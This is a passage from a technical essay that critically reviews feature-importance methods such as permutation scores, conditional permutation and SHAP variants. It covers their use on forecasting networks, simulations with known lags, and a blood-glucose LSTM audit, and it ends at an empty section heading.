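The conditional permutation score of a is 0 in both models, even though half of the averaging network's output comes from a. Once b is known, neither the original nor the replacement value of a adds information about the target, so replacing a does not make the network less accurate. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a can compare the new outputs with the model's original outputs instead of the target. The mean squared change in output when a is replaced is 0.095 for the averaging network and 0 for Model A.

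Chamma and colleagues tested ordinary and conditional permutation on deep neural networks. In one experiment, they generated 300 examples with 100 inputs in ten correlated groups. Five inputs, each from a different group, determined the outcome. As the correlation within groups rose from 0 to 0.8, the false-positive rate of ordinary permutation rose above the 5 per cent target, while that of conditional permutation stayed within it. In another experiment, with 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.8, only conditional permutation met the target in all five kinds of simulated data.

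However, the two methods ranked relevant inputs above irrelevant ones almost equally well. This is consistent with the ten-input simulation, where the ranking went wrong mainly among inputs that all affected the target. Ordinary permutation may therefore be adequate for finding a shortlist of inputs, but less reliable for deciding how long the list should be or which relevant input matters most.

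On data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, ordinary permutation found 66 brain measurements important for predicting age. Conditional permutation did not find 16 of them important. Chamma and colleagues regard those 16 as spurious results of correlation, though they acknowledge that the correct answer for real data is unknown.

Conditional permutation has a serious weakness. As Chamma and colleagues point out, two very highly correlated inputs both score about 0, because each is predictable from the other. In a time series, this can affect almost every lag. Suppose each value depends on the past only through the one before it, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. The two neighbours of a lag in the middle of the window then leave only about 10 per cent of its variance unpredictable. In a linear model, conditional permutation would cut that lag's score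 to about a tenth of its ordinary permutation score. In a smoother series, all the lags could score close to 0, even if the forecast depends entirely on them.

Chamma and colleagues suggest extending the method to groups of inputs, which for a series could be blocks of neighbouring lags. Their p-values require independent examples. Overlapping windows from a single series are not independent, so an auditor would probably get p-values that are too small.

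### Removing an input and refitting

The auditor can avoid off-distribution inputs by training a new model without the input and measuring how much accuracy falls. If Model A's developer retrained it without b, the best forecast would be 0.9a, and the error would rise by 0.19. This is half the conditional permutation score, because the new model uses the best guess of b, whereas conditional permutation supplies a plausible but wrong value.

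Hooker and Mentch tried this method along with conditional permutation and two variants that shuffle an input before retraining. In the ten-input simulation, all four ranked the inputs in much the same order, whether the model was a forest, a network or a linear model. They also ranked x₁ and x₂ lower when the two were correlated, since each could make up for the loss of the other. Relative to the coefficients, these methods underrate the pair, whereas ordinary permutation had overrated it, but their scores are reasonable as measures of the information each input adds to the others. Hooker and Mentch advise auditors to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together, because the joint importance of a pair can't be calculated from the two separate scores.

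They also compared the methods on real data, using a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature looked important by the forest's ordinary permutation score but ranked low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. Both results may be right if other inputs can stand in for temperature. The first forest may rely on temperature, and a forest without access to it may do nearly as well.

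An auditor can't use refitting to find out whether a deployed network uses an input, because the new network may have learned something else. In the table above, removing *a* from the averaging network's inputs and refitting gives a score of −0.05. The score is negative because the original network's dependence on *a* made it less accurate than the refitted network, which outputs *b*.

Removing one input at a time and refitting would also require the auditor to train 168 networks for a window of 168 hourly loads, and random differences between training runs would add noise to each comparison. In a benchmark by Chamma and colleagues, this method kept false positives under control but often failed to detect inputs that mattered.

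### A test for extrapolation

In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose a less demanding first step, checking whether shuffling an input makes the model extrapolate. Their Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation (TRIP) works on random forests. When a tree makes a prediction for an example, it averages the outcomes of the training examples in the same rectangle, or leaf. TRIP measures the distance between the example and those training examples, averaged over all the trees. A large distance means the prediction comes from data unlike the example.

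Shuffling an input moves examples some distance from the training data even when the inputs are independent, so TRIP needs a baseline. Before training, the auditor adds a random input unrelated to everything else. After training, the auditor shuffles this baseline input and the input of interest in turn and compares the resulting distances. A low p-value means shuffling the input of interest moves examples unusually far from the training data, so its permutation score may be unreliable.

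In a simulation with 500 examples and eight inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated pair. For the six independent inputs, the median p-values were well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but fully dependent. An auditor who checked only a table of correlations would have missed this dependence. At a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.7, and ordinary permutation exaggerated importance only slightly.

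Foote and Krizanc judged TRIP by whether it flagged inputs whose ordinary scores were much higher than their conditional ones. But those scores measure different things, so a gap between them doesn't prove that the ordinary score is wrong. Neither does extrapolation, as the linear model in the ten-input simulation shows. A low p-value is best read as a warning that the score depends on predictions that were not checked against the training data.

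The test also has limits for sequence models. Neural networks have no leaves, so an auditor of an LSTM would need another measure of distance. With many inputs, most distances become similar, and TRIP stops distinguishing dependent inputs from the baseline. Foote and Krizanc saw this in simulations with up to 250 inputs and at most 150 examples. They suggest combining the inputs into a few summary variables and training the forest on those, but the auditor would then be examining a different model.

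### Credit for inputs with zero weight

SHAP has a different problem when an auditor estimates it from samples. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The units either send a pulse or stay silent at each time step, and the weights take only values such as 0 and 1. Some pixels have a weight of zero to every hidden unit, so they can't affect the output. These pixels provide a known answer, which is rare for a trained network.

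Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant if its absolute SHAP value exceeded a chosen threshold. On average, 47 per cent of the pixels counted as relevant had only zero weights.

| Sample size | Relevant pixels with only zero weights | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57 per cent | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46 per cent | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 37 per cent | 173.6 seconds |

They attribute these errors to SHAP treating the network as a black box, without using its weights. Sampling error seems a better explanation. Exact marginal SHAP gives zero to any input that never changes the output, even without access to the weights. The share of wrongly marked pixels also fell as the sample grew, as one would expect from sampling error. Conditional SHAP could credit such pixels even without sampling error, because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

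KernelSHAP can produce errors of this kind because it estimates all the SHAP values in one regression. If the inputs interact, the regression can't fit every sampled group exactly. In a limited sample, the leftover errors may happen to be larger when an unused pixel is among the known inputs, and the regression then gives that pixel a non-zero coefficient. Estimators that compare pairs of runs that differ in only one input don't have this problem, because changing an unused input doesn't change the model's output.

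Auditors can measure the noise directly by adding an input that the model is certain to ignore. For a load forecaster, they could write a small program that accepts 169 values and passes only the first 168 to the model. Any nonzero SHAP value for the last one is an error, and repeated runs show how large such errors typically are. This check requires no retraining, unlike the baseline input in TRIP.

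### Rankings that reverse after retraining

Even exact scores can change when the developer trains the same kind of model again. Suppose the target is 0.5a + 0.5b plus noise. One training run produces a network that outputs 0.6a + 0.4b, and another produces one that outputs 0.4a + 0.6b. Both have a mean squared error only 0.002 above the minimum, but a correct score ranks a first in one network and b first in the other.

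*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, turns this observation into a theorem. It calls a ranking of inputs faithful if it matches the scores in each model, stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce, and complete if it has no ties. The theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties if some pair of inputs can come out in either order across these models.

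The proof starts with two models that score a pair of inputs in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one input first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. The ranking therefore contradicts one model's scores, so it isn't faithful. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The theorem's practical importance, however, depends on how often retraining reverses the order of a pair.

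To estimate this, they surveyed 77 public datasets. On each one, they trained 20 models with different random seeds using XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, and ranked each model's inputs by mean absolute SHAP value. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in more than 10 per cent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable.

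A dataset counts towards this figure if even one pair of inputs is unstable. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs, which helps to explain why the rate was 93 per cent among those with at least 20 inputs. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the most important input changes. Caraker and colleagues believe that the true rate is higher, because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair, but they give the survey's chance of detection as 32 per cent in one place and about 60 per cent in another.

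Two inputs swap ranks between models only if they are both correlated and similar in importance. In a dataset of breast tumours, two measures of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped ranks in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. In a dataset of consumer loans, no pair of inputs was unstable. The applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

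Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP. On the tumour data, 91 per cent of all pairs were unstable with permutation importance, compared with 41 per cent with SHAP. This may be because shuffling a single input in these data barely affects accuracy, as in the scikit-learn example, so the scores are all close to zero and small random differences can easily reorder them.

Caraker and colleagues also separated the effect of retraining from sampling error. Across 20 neural networks trained on the tumour data, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable. When they kept one network and redrew only the background data for KernelSHAP, 11 per cent were unstable with 50 background examples and 4 per cent with 200. In this case, most of the instability came from real differences between the networks.

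The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 models and treat inputs with nearly equal averages as tied. These averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which may be what a scientist wants to know. But a bank that must explain a refused loan needs the scores of the model that made the decision, even if another training run would have given different ones.

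Peer-reviewed work had already established the main point, including work by Fisher and colleagues on how much equally accurate models can vary in their reliance on a feature. According to Caraker and colleagues, Laberge and colleagues (2023) found that a set of equally good models supports only a partial ranking of features, in which some pairs have no order. The theorem adds a simple proof that this is unavoidable whenever good models rank a pair differently.

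The same reasoning suggests that when a forecasting model is retrained, adjacent lags far in the past, such as hours 150 and 151 of a week-long window, will often swap ranks because they are highly correlated and about equally important. The most recent lag will usually keep its rank if it matters much more than the others.

The evidence for words is thinner. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with five random seeds to classify the sentiment of sentences. They ranked words by how much attention each received, and 14.5 per cent of the pairs of neighbouring tokens were unstable. For example, "not" and "bad" swapped order in 40 per cent of comparisons. Attention weights are neither SHAP values nor permutation scores, and Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary.

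## Simulated series in which the true lags are known

Researchers can test importance scores for forecasting models by simulating a series with known lags. As with correlated table columns, the network may have learned a different rule from the one that generated the data, and it can learn such a rule with little loss of accuracy when the series is autocorrelated.

### How a network can miss a planted lag

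Suppose the water level at a river gauge equals the level at an upstream gauge five hours earlier, plus noise. The upstream level and the noise both have variance 1. Each upstream reading depends on the past only through the one before it, and neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9. A network that receives the last 24 hourly upstream readings could learn to use the one from five hours ago. It could instead estimate that reading from the ones four and six hours ago. The error in that estimate has a variance of only 0.19/1.81, or about 0.105, so the network's mean squared error would be about 1.105 instead of 1.

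A correct score for the second network gives the planted lag zero. An experimenter who treats the generating rule as the right answer would count this as a failure of the score. Conditional SHAP would give the lag a nonzero score, because the lag carries information about the output, and the experimenter would mistakenly count that as a success.

Because the experimenter chose the noise, they know the lowest error any model can reach, and an error well above it suggests that the network has missed something. If the upstream readings were independent of one another, the neighbouring lags would be useless for prediction, and ignoring the planted lag would double the error from 1 to 2. An accurate network would then almost certainly be using the planted lag, but the test would leave out the correlation between readings, which is the main difficulty of a real series.

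*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), by Ismail and colleagues, is an early benchmark of this sort, and later authors cite it as a model for their own synthetic tests. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark showed saliency scores, which usually rely on a network's gradients, do not reliably find what matters over time and fail to distinguish which variable matters from when it matters.

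### An autoregressive series with an unused lag

In July 2026, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, tested two new scores on a series with the rule

y(t) = 0.4 y(t−1) + 0 y(t−2) − 0.5 y(t−3) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. They generated 1,000 values, trained an LSTM with nine lags as inputs on the first 800 and computed the scores on the rest.

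The first score Cardenas and colleagues use is based on ghost variables, which Delicado and Peña proposed in 2023. A ghost variable is an estimate of one lag from all the others, made here by linear regression. The auditor replaces the lag's true value with this estimate and measures either the mean squared change in the forecast or the rise in the squared error. Cardenas and colleagues call the list of scores, one per lag, the autorelevance function.

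The method is close to conditional permutation, but it doesn't add a random remainder to the guess. The ghost score of b for Model A, which outputs the recent lag b and ignores the older lag a, is therefore 0.19, half the conditional permutation score. The score can also depend on how the effect is measured. For the network that outputs the average of a and b, when the target is b plus noise, the score of a is 0.0475 by the change in the forecast and −0.0475 by the change in the error. As with conditional permutation, only the change in the forecast shows that the network uses a.

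The table shows what the scores should be for a model that has learned the generating rule exactly. These scores follow from the coefficients and the noise.

| Lag | Coefficient | Correlation with the target | Ghost score | Ordinary permutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.52 | 0.054 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |

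Cardenas and colleagues chose this series because the second lag has no direct effect, so a good importance measure should give it a score near zero. But the second lag is also nearly uncorrelated with the target, so we could rule it out from a table of correlations alone. The fourth lag is a better test because it also has no direct effect, but its correlation with the target is as strong as the first lag's.

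### Filling in missing lags with the model's own forecast

The second score, the partial autorelevance function, is a Shapley value that measures each lag's contribution to accuracy. The value of a group of lags is the amount by which supplying them to the model lowers its mean squared error, compared with setting every lag to its training mean. Cardenas and colleagues divide each lag's Shapley value by the total, so the scores add up to 1. They fill in a missing lag with the model's own one-step forecast of it, which keeps the window closer to a real series than a constant would and needs no second model.

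The filled-in values depend on the known lags, so this score can credit a lag that the model ignores, much as conditional SHAP does. Suppose Model A forecasts a stationary series with variance 1, in which each value depends on the past only through the value before it. If b is missing, Model A replaces it with its forecast from a, which is a itself. Knowing only a then lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.38, and knowing b lowers it to 0.2. Lag a gets 39 per cent of the credit, although the model doesn't use it, and b gets 61 per cent.

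For the LSTM, both scores ranked lags 1 and 3 highest with every measure of the effect that Cardenas and colleagues used. Both lags scored much higher than any other, including lags 2 and 4. The network's test error was 0.701, compared with 0.644 for a linear model whose order an automatic procedure had correctly chosen. These figures seem to refer to a standardised series, because always forecasting the mean of the original series would give an error of only about 0.44. On the standardised scale, the noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.57. The LSTM had therefore learned much of the rule, though less than the linear model.

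With the linear model, the partial autorelevance function also gave small non-zero scores to some lags besides 1 and 3, as one would expect if filling in values shifts credit between lags. In a second simulation, the series also depended on its three previous noise terms. The second lag then had a small but noticeable score in the linear model, although its coefficient in the generating formula was still 0. This score is probably right, because rewriting the formula in terms of past values alone gives the first three lags coefficients of about 0.60, 0.28 and −0.70.

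A third series was nonlinear and depended on lags 1, 12 and 13, with coefficients that changed according to whether the value 12 steps earlier was positive. Both scores identified all three lags in a convolutional network. But the network's test error (0.479) was slightly higher than a linear seasonal model's (0.470), so the network may not have learned much of the nonlinearity. On real airline passenger numbers, the scores for another convolutional network identified lags 1, 12 and 13, which are in the usual model of these data, and lag 9, which is not. Nobody knows whether the network uses lag 9.

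Cardenas and colleagues warn that if a model forecasts badly, its filled-in values add noise and can make the scores misleading. They don't report ordinary SHAP values or permutation importance for any of these models. If a network had learned the first rule exactly, ordinary permutation importance and marginal SHAP would also give lags 2 and 4 a score of zero. The simulations therefore show that the new scores work on a few easy series, but they don't show that the old ones fail there.

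### Finding both the variable and the time

When a series has several variables, importance scores have to identify the right variable as well as the right time. TempShap, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates a Shapley value for each combination of a variable and a time step, called a cell. It first replaces every cell with its variable's training mean, then restores the cells one at a time in a random order and records how much each one reduces the squared error. It repeats this in the reverse order and averages the two results for each cell.

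In the main test, an LSTM received 24 time steps of eight variables. The variables formed two blocks, and those within a block were correlated at each step. One variable affected the target only at steps 8 to 11, counting the oldest step as 0, and a variable from the other block affected it only at steps 16 to 19. TempShap ranked these two variables highest. To summarise when each variable mattered, Zhao and colleagues averaged the time steps, weighting each step by the variable's mean absolute score at that step. The averages were 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true centres of 9.5 and 17.5.

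They then compared several methods on narrower planted windows, with centres at 9 and 17.

| Method | What it scores | Both variables in the top two? | First centre (true: 9) | Second centre (true: 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapG, by variable | Whole histories | Yes | – | – |
| WindowSHAP | Stretches of time | – | – | – |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Groups of variables over stretches of time | No | 13.0 | 11.5 |
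| PAX-TS | Cells | Yes | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| ShapG, by cell | Cells | Yes | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| TempShap | Cells | Yes | 9.4 | 16.4 |

ShapG is a Shapley method that considers only groups of related inputs, while PAX-TS changes inputs one at a time. A variable with equal scores at all 24 steps would have a centre of 11.5, which is the same as the GroupSegment-SHAP estimate. Any credit spread evenly over the window moves an estimate towards 11.5, which probably explains why most of the estimates are too close to the middle.

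Only the methods that scored individual cells found both the variables and the times. These included permutation importance applied to one cell at a time, so success in this test depended on the size of the unit scored and did not require the Shapley rule.

However, the inputs in these simulations are independent over time. A network that used a variable one step too early or too late would learn nothing about the target from it, so training strongly favours the planted steps. The correlation within blocks makes the right variable harder to identify, but not the right lag. In the river example, by contrast, a network can skip the planted lag and its error rises by 0.105. TempShap's success here is therefore weak evidence that it can tell neighbouring hours apart in an electricity load series.

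Zhao and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on what the network learned. They trained a linear forecaster on real data, whose exact SHAP values can be calculated from its coefficients. With the prediction as the payoff, TempShap reproduced these values exactly on all three datasets. This confirms that the estimator is correct for linear models, where an auditor could read the coefficients instead.

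### Redundant variables and the choice of players

In another simulation, two variables were noisy copies of one signal that determined the target. Zhao and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy when both were missing and compared it with the loss each method attributed to the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, TempShap attributed 104 per cent of the measured loss to the pair, on average over ten repetitions. Replacing one cell at a time with its mean attributed only 50 per cent, because the other copy still supplied part of the signal, as redundant lags do under permutation importance.

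Exact Shapley values did not guarantee a sensible total. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole variables as players, these values gave the pair 347 per cent of its joint effect, and the split between the two copies varied between repetitions. They suggest that removing the whole history of one copy but not the other creates a strongly off-distribution input. The two games also group the inputs differently, so their totals need not agree. Grouping a variable's lags to deal with autocorrelation can therefore worsen the problems caused by correlation between variables.

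Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the rankings are useful on real data. They deleted cells from the most to the least important and measured how fast accuracy fell, using three datasets, three types of forecaster and three training runs for each combination. When they replaced deleted cells with the mean, TempShap's ranking beat that of PAX-TS in 24 of the 27 runs. When they used values that were likely given the remaining cells, it won only 3. TempShap also replaces deleted cells with the mean, which gives it an advantage in the first test. Neither test shows which cells the forecaster relies on.

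### Planted blocks and distractors

GroupSegment-SHAP came last in the comparison above, but Kim and Park had reported good results for it in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (January 2026). They argue that evidence in a series often consists of several variables changing together over a stretch of time. Their method first groups variables that depend on one another, then divides the window separately for each group at the points where the distribution of the values changes. Each group of variables over each stretch of time is one player, and the method replaces a missing player's values with the means of its variables.

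Kim and Park generated windows of 100 steps and 12 variables, divided into blocks by four groups of variables and five stretches of time. The target depended on one block in the first setting and on two in the second. The third setting added distractors, which are correlated patterns that have no effect on the target. To score each method, they compared the cells it marked as important with the cells that determined the target. The score is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

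| Method | One block | Two blocks | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.089 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.073 | 0.089 | 0.082 |
| SequenceSHAP | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.350 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 0.447 | 0.311 | 0.451 |

If a method marks as many cells as the experimenter planted, a score of 0.447 means that about 62 per cent of the marked cells are correct, and a score of 0.08 means that about 15 per cent are. KernelSHAP had to score 1,200 cells under the same limit on model runs as every other method, so sampling error probably explains much of its low result.

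The distractors made almost no difference to any of the methods, but this setting mainly tests whether the model learned to ignore them. All the methods replace missing values with the mean, whatever the known values are, so an exact calculation would give a distractor a score of zero whenever the model ignores it. Kim and Park don't name the model used in these tests, report its accuracy or state how strong the correlation was.

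Kim and Park acknowledge that the test may favour their method, because they planted the kind of block it is designed to detect. The same applies to TempShap, because Zhao and colleagues planted effects in single variables, which a method that merges correlated variables can't separate. Each method did best on data whose planted effects matched the units it scores, but an auditor of a real forecaster doesn't know in advance which kind of pattern the network has learned.

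### Applying SHAP to the generating process

Hertel and colleagues obtained reference explanations by applying SHAP to the program that generated their synthetic loads. These explanations show how much each input should matter, whereas a list of planted lags shows only which inputs should matter. The program builds two weeks of hourly loads from a daily pattern, smaller patterns for weekends and holidays, a seasonal shift and a factor that rescales the load. The data also include two noise inputs that have no effect on the load. To calculate the reference explanations, Hertel and colleagues redrew each missing input 1,000 times and averaged the resulting loads.

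They redrew the missing inputs without creating impossible combinations. If the past load was known, for example, they also kept fixed the calendar and daily pattern that had produced it. The reference is therefore a form of conditional SHAP, meant to be true to the data.

The paper compared its own model, SHAPformer, a transformer that can run with inputs missing, with an ordinary transformer. SHAPformer's importance scores were close to the reference, except that the month scored too low. The ordinary transformer's scores came from the Permutation Explainer, a sampling method for marginal SHAP. These scores differed from the reference, especially for the past load, the hour and the day of the week, but were correctly almost zero for the noise inputs.

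Both models forecast about equally well, with typical errors of 0.060 and 0.059 when the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.05, but the gap between their explanations could have several causes. The ordinary transformer may rely more on the calendar and less on the past load, since each can partly replace the other. Marginal SHAP would also differ from a conditional reference even if both models had learned the same function. Hertel and colleagues used only two random orders of the more than 2,000 inputs for these plots, so sampling error may have contributed too. Separating these causes would require applying marginal SHAP to SHAPformer or conditional SHAP to the ordinary transformer.

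The test is clearest for the noise inputs, which are unrelated to everything else, so marginal and conditional SHAP should both give them zero if the model ignores them. Dividing credit among inputs that all carry information about the load is harder, and the reference division is right only for an auditor who wants scores that are true to the data.

### Should scores change smoothly over time?

A test that needs no planted lag is to check whether the explanation stays similar when the window moves forward by one step. In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a measure of this kind. They compute the distance between the explanations at each pair of neighbouring steps, average these distances to get the drift, and define

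temporal reliability = 1 / (1 + drift).

A score of 1 means the explanation never changes. Sengupta and colleagues trained an LSTM on hourly electricity loads from five Norwegian zones and found a drift of 0.875 for DeepSHAP, which gives a reliability of 0.53. They describe such results as failures, but DeepSHAP was slightly more stable than the other standard methods they tried on this network. Permutation importance had a drift of 0.937 and Integrated Gradients 0.949.

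The baselines raise doubts about the reliability measure. A method that assigned random scores had a drift of only 0.006 on the same data, which gave it a reliability of 0.99. In a separate comparison, a constant explanation had a reliability of 1, although the inputs it selected had no predictive value. An explanation based on the network's gradient had a reliability of only 0.21, but a simple model using the inputs it selected explained 87 per cent of the variance in the target. Sengupta and colleagues accept that stability alone does not make an explanation useful, but they still consider it necessary.

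Even that is too strong for stability over time. On a series with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, Model A's exact marginal SHAP values are 0 for the older lag and b for the recent one. When the window moves forward, b takes its next value, and the average size of this change is about 0.36. The reliability is then 0.74, even though the explanation is exactly right at every step. With less autocorrelation, the correct scores would change more and the reliability would be lower.

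Explanations of some models should change suddenly. In the nonlinear series of Cardenas and colleagues, the coefficients switch when the value 12 steps earlier changes sign, so a correct explanation of a network that has learned this rule has to change abruptly too. A load forecaster may likewise respond differently once a holiday enters the window. Sengupta and colleagues allow for abrupt changes when the system changes, but these changes still count as unreliability in their formula. If each input is a lag, every reading also moves to a different position when the window moves, so the explanation of a network that keeps responding to the same spike in load will credit a different lag each hour.

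Large drift in DeepSHAP values between neighbouring windows can come from estimation error. An auditor can check for this by explaining the same window several times, with new background data each time. If the values vary nearly as much as they do between neighbouring windows, the drift is mostly noise.

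## Audits of recurrent networks on real data

Researchers can choose which lags matter in synthetic data, but not in patient records or river gauge readings. An auditor who finds something odd in a SHAP plot of a network trained on real data therefore needs a separate way to check whether the network behaves as the plot suggests. One audit of blood glucose forecasters includes such a check.

### Two glucose forecasters with almost the same error

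In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs to forecast glucose levels 30 and 60 minutes ahead for one patient with type 1 diabetes. The inputs were her glucose sensor readings, the insulin from her pump and the carbohydrates she recorded eating, all at five-minute intervals. They trained the networks on her first six weeks of data and tested them on the last ten days.

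The team built two designs, each with a single layer of 64 LSTM units. The plain network received the three inputs as recorded. For the filtered network, two fixed filters first spread each insulin dose over six hours and each meal's carbohydrates over a slow absorption curve. The filtered inputs estimate how much insulin is still active in the body and how much food has yet to reach the blood.

| | Plain network | Filtered network |
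|---|---|---|
| Error at 30 minutes (root mean squared error, mg/dl) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Error at 60 minutes | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| SHAP values of insulin | Positive overall | Mainly negative |
| SHAP values of carbohydrates | Mixed at 30 minutes, positive at 60 | Mainly positive |

The plain network was very slightly more accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it. But in its summary plots, insulin appeared to raise the glucose forecast, even though insulin is given to lower glucose.

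### Why insulin seemed to raise glucose

Patients usually take insulin when they eat, in a dose nearly proportional to the carbohydrates in the meal. Suppose a patient takes one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate at every meal. Over the forecast period, each gram raises her glucose by 3 mg/dl and each unit of insulin lowers it by 20 mg/dl. A meal with 50 grams and 5 units then raises her glucose by 150 − 100 = 50 mg/dl. A network that ignores food and adds 10 mg/dl for every unit of insulin also forecasts a rise of 50, and its forecasts are correct for all her other meals too. But if she takes 5 units without eating, her glucose should fall by 100, while the network still forecasts a rise of 50.

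The training data can't distinguish the two rules, just as they couldn't distinguish Models A and C when the two lags were exact duplicates. Missing records make this worse, because when a meal goes unrecorded, the data show glucose rising after a dose of insulin without any food, which favours the wrong rule. Another person in the same dataset recorded only 31 of at least 141 meals. Prendin and colleagues chose their patient because she kept the most complete records of the 12 people in the dataset, so networks trained on the others might well learn the wrong rule more often.

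In the raw data, a meal and its insulin dose are two spikes at the same moment. The filters help by making one fade faster than the other, which gives the network a difference to learn from. The network still has to learn from the data whether insulin raises or lowers glucose.

### Which version of SHAP found the error

Prendin and colleagues don't name their SHAP estimator or background data in the article, though both can change the result. They define the value function by a conditional expectation, as Lundberg and Lee did, but they give the formula for marginal SHAP for the linear model they use as an illustration.

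One example in the paper suggests that it used marginal SHAP or something close to it. At a dinner of about 90 grams of carbohydrates with more than 5 units of insulin, the filtered network's SHAP values were 0.76 for carbohydrates and −0.27 for insulin. If the dose had followed exactly from the meal and the network simply added the two effects, conditional SHAP would have split the total of 0.49 equally, giving insulin a positive value of about 0.25. This evidence is not conclusive, because real doses are only roughly proportional to meals.

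If insulin doses had been exactly proportional to food, conditional SHAP would have given insulin a positive value in both networks, and an auditor could not have used it to tell them apart. Marginal SHAP can reveal the difference because it runs each network on insulin without food and on food without insulin. The usual objection to marginal SHAP is that it uses combinations like these, which are rare in the training data.

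In this case the objection loses most of its force, because the forecasts were meant for a dosing tool that creates such combinations itself. Two hours after a meal, if glucose is above 180 mg/dl, the tool keeps the glucose and carbohydrate inputs fixed and tries a range of insulin doses. It recommends the dose i with the lowest cost

J(i) = (forecast with dose i − 120)² + 10i²,

where 120 mg/dl is the target and the second term discourages large doses. The patient's treatment depends on how the network responds to insulin that arrives without a new meal. An explanation restricted to realistic combinations would leave out the very behaviour that sets the dose.

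If the forecast is 220 mg/dl without extra insulin, one unit raises it to 230 under the wrong rule from the example above, and the cost rises from 10,000 to 12,110. Larger doses raise the cost further, so the tool recommends no extra insulin. Under the correct rule, the cost is lowest at about 4.9 units.

Marginal SHAP still doesn't match the tool exactly, because it also averages over combinations such as food with no insulin, or a glucose reading from one moment with a meal from another. An auditor with access to the network could imitate the tool directly by taking real moments two hours after a meal, changing only the insulin and checking whether the forecast falls.

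### What the replayed meals confirmed

Prendin and colleagues ran the tool only in simulation. They fitted a physiological model of glucose and insulin to the hours after a meal, then used it to calculate what would have happened if the patient had followed the tool's advice. They limited this to eight-hour periods in which she ate nothing more and took no corrective insulin, which left five periods.

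| Advice | Median time in range, 30-minute forecasts | Median time in range, 60-minute forecasts | Median number of extra doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 60.9% | – |
| From the plain network | 60.9% | 60.9% | 0 |
| From the filtered network | 80.7% | 79.2% | 1 |

Time in range is the share of glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dl. The plain network never led to an extra dose, so its results are the same as those without advice. The median time below 70 mg/dl, where glucose becomes dangerously low, was zero in every case.

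For an audit of the network, the most informative result is the tool's failure to recommend a dose. At a forecast of 220 mg/dl, the tool chooses one unit over none if that unit lowers the forecast by as little as 0.05 mg/dl. So if it tried doses of about one unit and still recommended nothing, the plain network's forecast can hardly have fallen at all. This evidence comes from the network's own responses, independently of SHAP, and it agrees with the summary plot.

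The gain in time in range is weaker evidence. The simulator is built so that insulin lowers glucose, and the patient's glucose was above the range for 39.1 per cent of the time in the median period, so almost any moderate extra dose would have helped. The study did not test a simple rule, such as two units whenever glucose is above 180, which would have shown whether the filtered network's forecasts added anything. The results also varied a lot across the five periods. Time in range had an interquartile range of 42.2 to 72.4 per cent without advice and 63.0 to 84.9 per cent with the filtered network's 30-minute forecasts.

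Prendin and colleagues write that SHAP "unambiguously" shows that only the filtered network learned the physiological relationship. That claim is too strong for summary plots alone, because a positive SHAP value needn't mean that more insulin would raise the forecast, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. The tool's behaviour provides the missing evidence, but only for five meals and one patient. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, Khadem, Nemat and colleagues (2026) stress how much people with this disease differ from one another. Prendin and colleagues also have only one network of each design per forecast horizon, so they can't show how often retraining would produce the same error.

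Prendin and colleagues also acknowledge that a missing input can make SHAP values misleading about physiology. Exercise lowers glucose, and if it coincides with meals but is not among the inputs, a network may learn to associate food with lower glucose. The summary plot would then show carbohydrates with low or negative SHAP values. These values would describe the network correctly, but someone who knows physiology would have to recognise the problem and look for the missing input.

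### Fraud alarms and the client's age

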